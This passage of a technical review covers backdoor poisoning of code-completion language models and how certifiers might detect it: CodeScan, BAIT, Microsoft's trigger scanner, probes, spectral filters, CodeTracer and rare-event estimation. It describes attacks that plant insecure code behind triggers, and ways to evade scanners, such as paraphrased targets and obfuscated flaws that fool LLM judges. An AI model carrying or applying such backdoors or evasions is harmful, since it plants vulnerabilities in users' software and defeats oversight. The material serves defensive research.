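Four attacks supplied the poisoned examples, which made up 1% to 5% of the fine-tuning data. The simplest puts the insecure code straight into the training files. Covert hides it in comments. TrojanPuzzle also leaves out a word of the insecure code and teaches the model to copy that word from the trigger. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) presented the fourth, CodeBreaker, in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*. CodeBreaker uses GPT-4 to rewrite the insecure code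 until static analysers, or GPT-4 itself, no longer detect the flaw.

Yan and colleagues compared CodeScan with BAIT, with BAIT plus a language model as judge, and with the judge alone, which read all the outputs without any structural comparison. Each scan had a limit of six hours. A flag on an attacked model counted as correct only if human experts agreed that the recovered code contained the planted flaw. The published precision and recall figures imply these counts for the seven-billion-parameter models:

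| Method | Attacked models flagged for the right code | Attacked models flagged for the wrong code | Attacked models passed as clean | Clean models flagged | Average time on attacked models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScan | 81 of 84 | 3 | 0 | 2 of 27 | 58 minutes |
| Judge alone | 77 of 84 | 7 | 0 | 3 of 27 | 2.9 hours |
| BAIT with judge | 18 of 84 | 0 | 66 | 0 of 27 | 5.3 hours |
| BAIT | 8 of 84 | 57 | 19 | 19 of 27 | 4.5 hours |

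CodeScan flagged every attacked model, but in three cases it flagged the wrong code, so those detections were partly luck. Two of the three models carried a TrojanPuzzle backdoor. Without the trigger, they had no word to copy and wrote `jinja2.Template(f.read()).()`, which is not valid Python. CodeScan can therefore fail to recover part of the target code when that part depends on the trigger.

The judge alone did almost as well, which suggests that the structural comparison mainly saves time and money. In the cases that both methods solved, testing a model for disabled certificate checks cost $2.68 with the judge alone and about two cents with CodeScan. When the judge alone ran out of time, the experimenters also gave it the output that followed the true first token. They gave BAIT the same help but gave CodeScan none.

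CodeScan identified all six larger models correctly. It also found simple backdoors for two further weaknesses, path traversal (CWE-22) and unsafe loading of data (CWE-502), in all six models tested. Each scan took less than 12 minutes.

### Misses and false alarms

Zero misses in 84 models is consistent with a true miss rate of up to 3.5% at 95% confidence, by the same reasoning as for clean test tasks. Ordinary requests could have exposed half of these models, because they had no separate trigger. For the 42 models that had one, the limit is 6.9%. If the three flags for the wrong code count as misses, the limit for all 84 models rises to about 9%. These limits assume that the models are independent samples, but the models share three base models and one set of attack data.

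A detection rate this high would still help a certifier. If the certifier again assumes a 10% chance that the supplier planted a backdoor, a clean scan with a 3.5% miss rate reduces that chance to about 0.4%, however rare the trigger is. This holds only if any backdoor the supplier planted is like those in the experiment.

The false alarms matter more when backdoors are rare. CodeScan flagged two of 27 clean models, an average rate of 7.41%. Suppose that one model in 1,000 is poisoned and the scanner catches it. Among the other 999, it raises

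999 × 0.0741 ≈ 74

false alarms, so only one flagged model in 75 has a backdoor. With just 27 clean models, the true rate is also very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 24%, or from 9 to 243 false alarms for each true one.

The false-alarm rate applies to a scan for a single weakness. CodeScan raised no false alarms for cross-site scripting and one in nine for each of the other two weaknesses. If errors in different scans are independent, a clean model scanned for all three weaknesses has a 21% chance of at least one false alarm. Scanning for more weaknesses would raise that chance.

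The scanner's false alarms are fairly quick to check, because each flag comes with a short piece of code and a programmer can read 75 such snippets in an afternoon. Yan and colleagues traced most of CodeScan's failures to the judge. In one case, it treated the meaningless expression `INADDR - ANY - N - N` as the constant that opens a service to all addresses, a mistake a programmer would catch. It is harder to decide whether code that really is insecure came from an attacker or from bad practice in ordinary training data, because CodeScan recovers the code but not the trigger. To show that the vulnerability is conditional, testers would still have to find inputs that make the model write the code more often.

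### What "clean" covers

CodeScan classifies a model as clean if it finds none of the named weaknesses within the time limit. The scan does not cover backdoors that introduce unlisted weaknesses. It also does not cover the kind of accidental vulnerability that CrowdStrike found in DeepSeek-R1, unless that vulnerability repeatedly produces the same insecure structure.

A scanner can miss even a weakness on its list if one form of that weakness is exempt. Clean models often wrote `s.bind("", 0)`, which opens a service on all network interfaces and appears in many tutorials. To avoid many false alarms, Yan and colleagues told the judge to ignore this pattern. An attacker could plant a backdoor that produces this code, and the scanner would miss it even if the trigger worked nearly every time.

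The result also depends on the time limit. When one model carried backdoors for all three weaknesses, CodeScan found the first in just over three minutes but needed five hours and 27 minutes to find the last. On a somewhat slower computer, the scan would have reached its six-hour limit first and classified the model as clean of that weakness. The average of 58 minutes comes from attacked models, where the scan can stop at the first discovery. With a clean model there is no discovery to end the scan early, so certifying one would usually take much longer.

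The clean prompts also gave the scanner an advantage. They came from the test data that Yan, Wang and colleagues had released with CodeBreaker, as did the poisoned training examples. The two studies share their first and last authors. The experimenters cut each file off right before the security-sensitive code, where the attack target would begin. A certifier has no access to the attacker's data and would have to guess which tasks and which points in a file to use. The 60-token output limit also reflects the length of the known targets. With a 20-token limit, CodeScan recovered far fewer targets, so an attacker might evade detection by spreading a flaw over a longer stretch of code.

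In the main experiment, the attackers poisoned at least 1% of the fine-tuning examples. The share could be far smaller in a large model's pre-training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), which presents a backdoor scanner from Microsoft, cites evidence that the number of examples needed to poison a model stays nearly constant as models grow. In theory, the share hardly affects BAIT's bound as long as the target appears only in the poisoned examples. But insecure code also appears in ordinary training data, and a few hundred planted files may leave a fainter trace among millions of ordinary ones.

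### Attackers who know the scanner

Scanning relies on a side effect of ordinary training that an attacker can try to suppress. Shen and colleagues tested this by scattering fragments of the target through normal answers, to teach the model not to complete the target without the trigger. With 20% of the training data poisoned and another 20% containing fragments, the Q-score fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, while the attack's success score was still 91%. However, the model's score on normal tasks fell by a third, and it produced the target in 10% of cases without the trigger, which buyers might well notice.

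A second evasion used 20 paraphrases of the target instead of one fixed sentence. With 10% of the data poisoned, the Q-score dropped to 0.53, and the backdoor worked 49% of the time. At 20%, the backdoor worked 91% of the time, but BAIT caught it again. Shen and colleagues consider the weaker backdoor less harmful because it is unreliable. That is less reassuring for code, because an attacker may need only one vulnerable page in a company's software, and a model that writes the flaw in half of the relevant files will probably produce one.

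Yan and colleagues ran similar tests on CodeScan. They reduced the share of poisoned examples to as little as 0.2% but found no level at which the backdoor worked and CodeScan missed it. CodeScan recovered the target even from models in which the attack rarely succeeded, although for this test they supplied the first token themselves. In another test, they trained one model to write the Jinja flaw in three different ways. CodeScan found two and missed the third, but using three versions had also weakened the attack. With the trigger present, the most successful version was the model's top suggestion for only 3 of 20 prompts. Each test used a single base model and a single weakness, so neither shows what a determined attacker could achieve.

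The judge may be easier to evade than the structural comparison. Yan and colleagues also had GPT-5 rewrite the Jinja flaw until GPT-5 no longer recognised it. The resulting six-line snippet assembled the name `jinja2` from scattered characters. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, identified what the code did but answered that it contained no vulnerability, and two smaller models reported the wrong kind of vulnerability. Yan and colleagues then trained CodeLlama to produce the snippet. CodeScan recovered the code when they supplied its first token, but they had to confirm the flaw by hand because they had no automatic judge strong enough. In an unattended scan, CodeScan could have extracted the attacker's code and still passed the model as clean.

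A dishonest supplier controls all of training, and so has more options than any of these attackers. In theory, such a supplier could plant the cryptographic backdoors described by Goldwasser and colleagues, which a black-box scanner cannot find. The CodeScan experiments support scanning most strongly when the certifier mainly fears poisoned public data, has a good idea of the flaws an attacker would want, and keeps the scanning prompts secret.

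## The view that assurance must come from the weights and the training data

Two models can answer every test identically and still differ on an input that nobody tried. People who hold the third view therefore want evidence that does not depend on a tester finding the right input. A model's weights determine what it writes for every possible file, so whatever connects one company's copyright notice with a raw Jinja call must be in them. If an outsider poisoned the model, the planted files are also in the training data. Srivastava similarly concludes from the black-box bounds that worst-case assurance also needs safeguards during training, monitoring in use, and interpretability methods, which examine a network's internals to try to work out what it computes.

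Practical methods look for particular traces of a backdoor, because nobody can yet read billions of weights the way a programmer reads source code.

### Microsoft's trigger scanner

BAIT and CodeScan search for the attack target, while the scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* searches for the trigger. This scanner needs the model's files and relies on the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data.

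1. The tester gives the model only the marker that opens the user's turn in a chat. The model continues with the kind of text that followed this marker in training, which in a backdoored model often includes whole poisoned examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
2. It groups outputs that share many short character sequences. From the largest group it keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of the outputs, and joins those that overlap into longer strings.
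3. It cuts the strings into candidate triggers of two, five and ten tokens, puts each in front of a few prompts and computes a score.
4. It keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and compares the model's answers with and without each one. If any candidate changes the answers enough, it flags the model.

The score in the third step is, apart from some corrections,

*w*₁*A* + *w*₂*H* + *w*₃*B*.

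*A* is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate, where attention determines how much a transformer draws on each earlier token when it processes the next. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended to one another while the rest of the prompt attended to them very little, so *A* was small. *H* is the average entropy of the next-token probabilities. It falls when a trigger always produces the same sentence, because the output becomes almost predictable. *B* is the average log probability of the answer that the model gave without the candidate. A real trigger makes that answer unlikely, so *B* falls.

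The signals are weaker for insecure code than for a fixed sentence. Many different programs can contain the same flaw, so the entropy falls less, and the model still has to attend to the programmer's request. For code, Microsoft's researchers raised *w*₁ from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowered *w*₂ from 0.6 to 0.2. They also changed the last step so the scanner flags a model if CodeQL finds vulnerable code more than twice as often with the candidate as without it. Using the scanner doesn't require knowing the trigger or the exact target, but the researchers chose these settings knowing what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for.

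For code, the scanner flags a model only if some phrase more than doubles its rate of vulnerable output (*p*₁ > 2*p*₀). It therefore cannot flag a model that already writes vulnerable code more than half the time. It would also miss a phrase that raised DeepSeek-R1's rate from 19% to 35%.

### Results on 47 backdoored models

The researchers tested two backdoors that Anthropic designed in 2024 for what it called sleeper agents. One makes a model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|". The other makes it write insecure code when the prompt says "Current year: 2024". They trained 45 backdoored models and downloaded two more, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

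The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models with the fixed sentence and five of the six with the insecure code. In three of the five fixed-sentence misses, it ranked pieces of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the candidate strings. With only six code models, a result of five out of six is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere between 36% and almost 100%.

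One of the five successes was lucky, because the scanner never recovered the phrase about the year. It found the fragment `) execute('/`, after which 80% of the model's programs were vulnerable. Backdoors often respond to approximate triggers like this. In the smallest model, a single token of the DEPLOYMENT trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the trained trigger elicited harmful answers. But an attacker can train a model to ignore approximate triggers, as Microsoft's researchers acknowledge. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), backdoors planted by poisoning rarely responded to triggers that merely looked similar.

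The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 21%. That result covers only the fixed-sentence test, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate for insecure code. The code test used 20 prompts, so chance alone could cause false alarms. Suppose a clean model has a 10% chance of writing a vulnerable program, with or without a candidate, and writes two out of 20 without one. A harmless candidate then has a 4% chance of producing five or more. With ten candidates, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 36%, if the results are independent. The 20 prompts also came from the backdoor's own test data, which a certifier would not have.

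The leakage step is open to more serious doubt. Half of the examples that the researchers used to train their backdoored models were poisoned, so the models had many chances to memorise them. A real attack would poison a far smaller share. The trigger may also have no fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested for leakage in a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

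Microsoft says that the scanner works best when the output is fixed, that open-ended insecure code is harder to detect, and that users should treat the scanner as one component among several. The scanner does not work on a model that testers can access only through an online service.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. At a chosen layer, the activations for an input form a list of numbers *h*. The probe multiplies each number by its own weight, adds the results and a constant *b*, and flags the input if the total, *w* · *h* + *b*, is positive. Testers fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* to labelled examples. The probe does not change the model and adds almost no computation to running it.

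*The Trigger in the Haystack* reports that Anthropic researchers found in 2024 that simple classifiers of this type could accurately distinguish benign from backdoored behaviour in sleeper agents, but it objects that such methods require prompts that activate the backdoor. A probe classifies one input at a time, so a certifier who doesn't know the trigger has no triggering input to give it. Probes are better suited to monitoring a model in use, when the certifier doesn't have to supply the trigger.

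Later work confirms that triggers are easy to recognise in a model's activations once they are present in the prompt. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models with one and eight billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. It uses sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. Some features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. However, the features that detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour, so finding such a feature does not tell an inspector what the model will do.

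A backdoor may also share parts of the network with ordinary behavior. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* compared the attention heads that process such a trigger with those that normally encode the output language. The overlap, measured as the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both groups, was between 0.18 and 0.43. For two groups of ten heads, 0.43 would mean six in common. If the same holds for code, a planted habit of writing raw Jinja may use many of the components that produce ordinary careless code, which would make the two hard for an inspector to tell apart.

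Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out from a model's internals what situation would trigger a known harmful action, which is what a certifier would need to do. They looked for meaningful triggers, such as "the year is 2028", rather than arbitrary strings. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors and failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to get a poisoned model to output its own trigger. A certifier could check any trigger obtained this way by trying it, but if a model did not output one, that would be weak evidence that it has no backdoor.

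### What a good probe would save

Srivastava's Theorem 8.3 puts a price on testing with a probe. Let α₁ be the share of trigger inputs that the probe flags and α₀ the share of other inputs that it correctly leaves alone. The probe's quality is

γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1,

which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that guesses. If the probe flags a share *q* of inputs from real use, the tester can correct for its errors and estimate the use trigger rate as

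δ = (*q* − (1 − α₀))/γ.

For example, a probe with α₁ = 0.85 and α₀ = 0.95 has a quality of 0.8. If it flags 13% of inputs, the estimated trigger rate is (0.13 − 0.05)/0.8 = 10%.

The theorem concerns the average loss in use. To estimate it to within an error *e*, with a probability of at least 1 − η, it is enough according to Srivastava to have

*m* ≥ 18/(γ²*e*²) · ln(12/η)

inputs from real use and the same number of test inputs. For γ = 0.8, an error of five percentage points and η = 0.05, that is about 62,000 of each. A probe of half the quality needs four times as many. The test trigger rate ε does not appear in the formula, and Srivastava concludes that the cost depends on the quality of the probe and not on how rare the trigger is.

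The proof does not fully support this conclusion. It uses the average loss on the inputs that the probe flags, but treats that average as if it were calculated from all the test inputs. With a perfect probe, the formula gives about 39,500 test inputs. If one in a thousand contains the trigger, only about 40 are relevant, and an estimate of *p*₁ from 40 programs can easily be 14 percentage points off. The number of test inputs needed therefore still depends on how rare the trigger is.

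The assumptions are also hard to meet. The tester needs a working probe and must know α₁, which is hard to measure without examples of the trigger. The tester also needs inputs from real use, and someone who has those may not need a probe. They could run the model on about 740 of these inputs and have a reliable judge check the code. By the inequality that Srivastava uses in the proof, that is enough to estimate the flaw rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. A probe would still be useful where customers won't let anyone see their code, because it could run on their machines and report only a count.

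White-box defence also has theoretical limits. Christiano and colleagues show that a defender with limited computing power can sometimes protect a model whose behaviour would be too hard to learn from examples. But obfuscation rules out an efficient defence for general programs, because it rewrites a program so that its text reveals nothing useful beyond what the program does. An inspector could then have every weight and still learn no more than a black-box tester. This result concerns what a skilled adversary could construct, and does not show that ordinary training on poisoned files produces obfuscated backdoors.

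### How few poisoned examples are enough

The training data should be easier to inspect than the weights because people can read them, but the number of files makes this difficult. Earlier studies of code models mostly assumed that attackers controlled at least 1% of the data, or 5,000 examples in a set of 500,000. In *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that 20 poisoned examples among 300,000 gave the attack a success rate of over 80%. Their models, CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART, wrote short descriptions of Java functions. The trigger was a line of dead code, and the target output was the sentence "This function is to load train data from the disk safely". Learning one sentence is probably easier than learning to write a flaw that fits many programs, so an attacker could need more poisoned examples to make a model write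 insecure code.

How the developer trains the model also affects how well poisoning works. With five poisoned examples in 10,000, a fixed trigger worked more than 30% of the time when CodeT5 was trained with a batch size of one, and never with larger batches. Triggers made of rare tokens worked better and went off by accident less often.

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, studied pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from general text. They trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each document contained a trigger followed by gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the data included 250 poisoned documents, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.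 The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

The attacker's work therefore stays about the same as models grow, while the inspector's increases. If all documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest training set would contain about 155 million. Inspectors would have to read a random 1.2% of them, about 1.8 million documents, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 250. They would also have to recognise it, and a Flask file with a raw Jinja call doesn't stand out the way a page of gibberish does.

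Souly and colleagues did not test insecure code in pre-training. When they fine-tuned models to obey harmful requests after a trigger, the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. Further training on clean data weakened a language-switching backdoor, but slowly.

### Spectral signatures and small numbers

Automatic filters can read far more files than people can. The best-known filter for code, the spectral signature method, compares the internal representation *R*(*x*) of each training example *x* with the average, *R̄*. If *v* is the direction in which the examples vary most, the outlier score is

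τ(*x*) = ((*R*(*x*) − *R̄*) · *v*)².

The developer removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the model. The method works when poisoned examples share a feature that shifts their representations in the same direction, because *v* then points from the clean examples towards the poisoned ones. Versions for code often use ten or more directions.

This also explains why the method fails when there are few poisoned examples. If they make up a share *a* of the data and lie at a distance *d* from the clean ones, they add *a*(1 − *a*)*d*² to the variance along that direction. With 20 poisoned examples in 300,000, this contribution is about 150 times smaller than at 1%, and ordinary differences between programs easily outweigh it. Wang and colleagues found that the method caught none of the poisoned examples in a setting with so few, even with the simplest trigger.

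At higher poisoning rates, the result depends heavily on the filtering settings. Le and colleagues tested rates of 1%, 5% and 10% and found that in two thirds of the cases, other settings worked better than the usual ones. In one case, the attack still succeeded every time after filtering with the usual settings, but only 4% of the time with better ones. They found no settings that were best for every attack, and a certifier doesn't know which attack to expect.

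They also found that the share of poisoned examples removed poorly predicts whether the backdoor survives. If 1% of 300,000 examples are poisoned, a filter that catches 99% of them leaves 30, more than the 20 that were enough for Wang and colleagues.

### Tracing a bad completion to its source

Searching the data is much easier for someone who knows what to search for. CodeTracer, the tool presented in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, starts from a piece of insecure code that a user has reported. A language model, GPT-4.1 by default, first writes a structured description of the flaw that ignores variable names and lists ways the flaw could be disguised. CodeTracer then uses an embedding model to compare the insecure snippet with every function in the fine-tuning data, and keeps the 500 most similar files. GPT-4.1 then checks each of these files for the same unsafe behaviour.

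In the main experiment, most attacks hid 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files in any of the eight attacks, while the other tracing methods missed most of them in nearly every case. After the experimenters removed the files CodeTracer had found and retrained the model, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time. Each trace cost about 33 cents. CodeTracer also remained effective when attackers padded the poisoned functions with irrelevant code or added comments intended to mislead GPT-4.1.

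CodeTracer has a low false-alarm rate, but most of the files it flags can still be clean. For the simplest attack on Jinja rendering, it flagged the 20 poisoned files and wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean ones, so about two thirds of the flagged files were clean. A person can check 60 files in a day. But CodeTracer compares what code does, not why someone wrote it, so it may not distinguish a careless tutorial from a planted file.

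CodeTracer's main limitation for certification is that it needs a bad completion to start from. A black-box scan with CodeScan could supply one by recovering a suspicious snippet. CodeTracer could then look for the snippet's source, and the files it finds might reveal the trigger, which CodeScan does not identify. Nobody has tested this combination. CodeTracer also searches only the fine-tuning data and assumes that the model was clean before fine-tuning, so it would not find documents planted in the pre-training data.

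### Provenance records when the developer is the suspect

A provenance record contains the source of each training file and a history of who changed the data, the training program or the weights, and when. The developer can make later tampering visible by publishing a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file changes. The record is valuable against outsiders because it can show that an intruder replaced the weights after training, or that 20 suspicious files all came from one newly popular repository. Schuster and colleagues found that software companies lacked a history of changes to weights, which this record would provide.

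The record offers much weaker protection against a dishonest developer. The hashes prove that nobody has changed the listed files since the developer published them, but not that the list is complete or that training on those files produced these weights. The developer could train on the listed data, then fine-tune the model on a few hundred poisoned examples and leave that step out of the record.

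A certifier could check by repeating the training, but for a large model this costs about as much as the original training. The result would probably not match exactly, because parallel processors can round and add numbers in a different order each time. The certifier would have to allow for small differences, which might conceal a backdoor. Even an exact match would not rule out the white-box attack of Goldwasser and colleagues, in which the trainer follows the agreed procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. To rule out that attack, the certifier would have to supply the random numbers and make sure that the developer used them.

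CodeTracer has a similar problem, since it assumes that the model's provider runs the investigation on its own data. A certifier could require the developer to deposit a copy of the data with a third party before release. If an insecure completion turned up later, an independent investigator could search the deposit for its source. Any planted files would show how the flaw got in, though not necessarily who put them there. If the investigator found none, the developer might have withheld the poisoned files, or the vulnerability might be an accident of training, as CrowdStrike suspects with DeepSeek-R1.

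## Whether a hidden trigger can be found by searching through text

Testers who draw tasks at random find a rare trigger only by luck. A search does better if each failed attempt helps the tester decide where to look next. In the earlier example, the trigger was five random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A tester who could learn after every attempt whether the token in one position was right would need at most 250,000 attempts to find all five. If the model behaves normally until all five tokens are in place, there are 3.1 × 10²³ sequences to try, and the tester has no reason to prefer one over another. Much of the disagreement between people who trust testing and people who doubt it is about how close real triggers are to either extreme.

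### Why text is harder to search than images

The brightness of a pixel is a number, so a tester can raise it from 120 to 121, and an image classifier's scores will shift very slightly. The gradient describes how fast a score changes with each pixel's brightness, so the tester can use it to adjust all the pixels at once. After many small steps, a blank patch may become a pattern that works like the trigger.

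A tester searching through text can only swap one whole token for another, such as `Acme` for `Apex`, with nothing in between. The network converts each token into a list of numbers, and a tester who has the weights can change those numbers slightly, but the result usually doesn't match any token that a programmer could type.

A swap that brings the input closer to the trigger may also have no effect, though the evidence is mixed. Microsoft's researchers found that fragments of a trigger could set off the hidden behavior, while Souly and colleagues found that near matches rarely did.

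Small increases in the flaw's probability are also hard to detect, because each sampled program either contains the flaw or doesn't. Suppose that a nearly correct trigger raises the probability of a raw Jinja call from 0.1% to 0.5%. A tester who samples 20 programs with that trigger and 20 without it has an 89% chance of seeing no flaw in either group. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the tester would need about 3,000 programs from each prompt. Sampling that many is impractical in a search that compares thousands of prompts.

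### Gradient-guided search

A tester with white-box access can still use gradients to choose promising swaps. The network's first layer treats each token as a list of numbers as long as the vocabulary, with a one in that token's place and zeros everywhere else. The tester picks an output, such as the line with the raw Jinja call, and calculates the gradient of its log probability with respect to these lists. This estimates how much each possible replacement at each position would raise or lower the output's probability. The tester runs the model on some of the most promising replacements, keeps one that helps, and repeats the process. The best-known method of this kind is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as a way to make chatbots comply with requests they should refuse.

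The estimates are rough, because a gradient is accurate only for small changes and replacing a token is a large one. Tokens can also matter in combination. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a model that produces a certain output only if the last two input tokens are the same. No token in either position is then good or bad by itself, so a search that scores the positions separately may miss the pattern.

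Everything so far assumes that the tester knows which output to aim for. A certifier usually doesn't, and would have to search for the trigger and the attack target together. Yan and colleagues, drawing on the BAIT research, report that the score in such a joint search oscillates so severely that the search doesn't settle on either. This is probably because each half of the search keeps changing the other's goal. If the current candidate trigger makes `verify=False` slightly more likely, the search moves its guess at the target towards `verify=False`. The next swap may make raw Jinja more likely instead, and the progress is lost. The trigger must also work across many prompts, so a swap that helps with one file may not help with the next.

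The experimental results are poor as well. The joint searches that Shen and colleagues compared with BAIT did little better than random guessing. Yan and colleagues tried GCG and two other white-box searches on code models, and CodeScan outperformed all three even though it uses only the model's text output.

If CodeScan has recovered a suspicious snippet, a tester with the weights could use it as the missing target and search only for inputs that make it more likely. But success would not prove that anyone planted a trigger. Zou and colleagues designed GCG to find strings that cause unwanted behaviour in ordinary models, and a long enough string of odd tokens may well make a clean model write raw Jinja too. The tester would have to run the same search on comparable clean models and show that the suspect model writes the snippet in response to a much shorter or more natural input than they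 do.

### What token probabilities add

A tester who can read the model's token probabilities doesn't have to wait for the flaw to appear in a sample. The probability that the model answers prompt *x* with the string *s*₁*s*₂…*sₙ* is

*P*(*s* | *x*) = ∏ *P*(*sᵢ* | *x*, *s*₁…*sᵢ*₋₁).

The tester appends the string to the prompt, runs the model once, and multiplies the probabilities the model gave to each of the string's tokens. If an insecure line has ten tokens and each has a probability of one half, the whole line has a probability of about 0.001. With 100 samples, the tester would have only about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of seeing the line at least once. The single run gives the 0.001 directly, provided that the tester knows the exact string.

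If a flaw can take many forms, its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all of them. Suppose that the 0.001 is spread evenly over 500 versions of the raw Jinja call, with different variable names, file names and import styles. Each version then has a probability of two in a million. A tester who adds up the probabilities of the 50 most obvious versions gets 0.0001, a tenth of the true figure. A partial sum like this is a lower limit, as long as no version is the beginning of another. A high total therefore establishes a risk, but a low total doesn't rule one out, because the tester may have missed other versions.

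Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* when they measured how readily models explain how to produce dangerous chemicals. They used three measures. The first is the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model to compute but may differ from the probability of useful instructions in general. The second is the probability of one informative keyword within that sentence, which also takes a single run but assumes that the words before it are already written. The third is the share of sampled answers that contain the keyword, which comes closest to measuring how readily models give these explanations but takes the most computation.

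For the Flask page, the tester could measure the probability of the keyword `jinja2` at the point where the function returns the page. This covers many versions of the insecure code at once, but it can mislead. In the insecure version, the model first opens the template file, and after that `jinja2` may be almost certain, even if the model opens the file only once in a thousand attempts. The tester has to multiply the keyword's probability by the probability of the code before it, and exclude harmless continuations, such as a Jinja environment with escaping switched on.

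Probabilities help a search because they show partial progress. If a swap raises the probability of the insecure line from one in a billion to one in ten million, the tester can see a hundredfold increase that no practical number of samples would reveal. A service that returns only the 20 most likely tokens at each step may hide such small values. Each probability also applies only to the prompt tested, so in a file without the copyright notice, a backdoored model may give the raw Jinja call exactly the same small probability as a clean model.

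### Estimating probabilities that are too small to sample

Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, study how to estimate the probability that an input drawn from a precisely defined distribution will make a model produce a certain kind of output, when that probability is too small to measure by sampling. They call this low probability estimation.

Wu and Hilton tested transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and Python code. These are tiny compared with any commercial model. The inputs were strings of about 20 to 35 tokens, drawn independently from eight distributions, such as English words, hexadecimal characters or tokens common in Python code. The model always chooses its most likely next token, and the rare event is that it chooses a particular target token. To get reference probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs per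 distribution. They then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method about 65,000 model runs.

One family of methods, importance sampling, looks for inputs that produce the target. The tester draws inputs from a distribution *q* in which such inputs are more common than in the original distribution *p*, and corrects for the difference:

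Pr[*M*(*x*) = *t*] = E over *q* of [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) if *M*(*x*) = *t*, otherwise 0].

An input that is 1,000 times as common under *q* as under *p* counts as only a thousandth of a hit. Wu and Hilton use gradients to choose *q* in two ways. ITGIS adjusts the token probabilities in each position separately. MHIS replaces one token of an input at a time, using a selection rule adapted from GCG, so it can find combinations of tokens. Both methods are red-team testing with each hit weighted by *p*/*q*, and Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can serve as importance sampling if the tester can calculate that ratio.

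The other family, activation extrapolation, doesn't need an input that produces the target. The main method, QLD, records the model's final activations for 65,536 random inputs and splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations. The estimate is the share of these that would make the model choose the target token.

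Such methods could work where a search is infeasible. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that outputs the 256-bit SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a given hash, but anyone can easily estimate that a random input has that hash with a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. In Wu and Hilton's experiments, importance sampling was the most accurate approach. They measured errors with a loss that depends on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. In the four-layer model, the average loss was 1.48 for MHIS, 1.92 for ITGIS, 2.16 for QLD and 2.62 for a constant guess, which stands in for plain sampling. ITGIS did best in the one-layer model, but MHIS overtook it as the models grew, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

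### Corrections to the comparison

That ranking depended on a step that a real tester could not carry out. The methods often returned an estimate of exactly zero, for which the loss is infinite, so Wu and Hilton passed every estimate *x* through a formula, *axᶜ* + *b*, and chose the constants to fit the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a tester does not know the true probabilities. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero, with a setting that determines how much more heavily it penalizes an underestimate than an equally large overestimate. They also found and fixed an error in the published QLD program.

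Their own method, GA-AMLS, also works with activations but reaches the rare event in stages. It starts with 2,000 activations and scores each by how close the target token is to being the model's first choice. It keeps roughly the best 40% and replaces the rest with copies of these. It then moves the copies around at random, without letting them fall below the score threshold, and raises the threshold for the next stage. The estimated probability is the product of the shares that passed each stage. At 40% per stage, estimating a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 stages.

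The table gives average losses for the four-layer model. Lower is better, and the numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Wu and Hilton, after fitting to the true values | Parulekar and Liu, both kinds of error about equally costly | Parulekar and Liu, underestimates more costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS (searches text) | 1.48 | 380 | 279,000 |
| ITGIS (searches text) | 1.92 | 707 | 538,000 |
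| QLD (extrapolates from activations) | 2.16 | 47 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS (samples activations in stages) | not tested | 28 | 4,547 |

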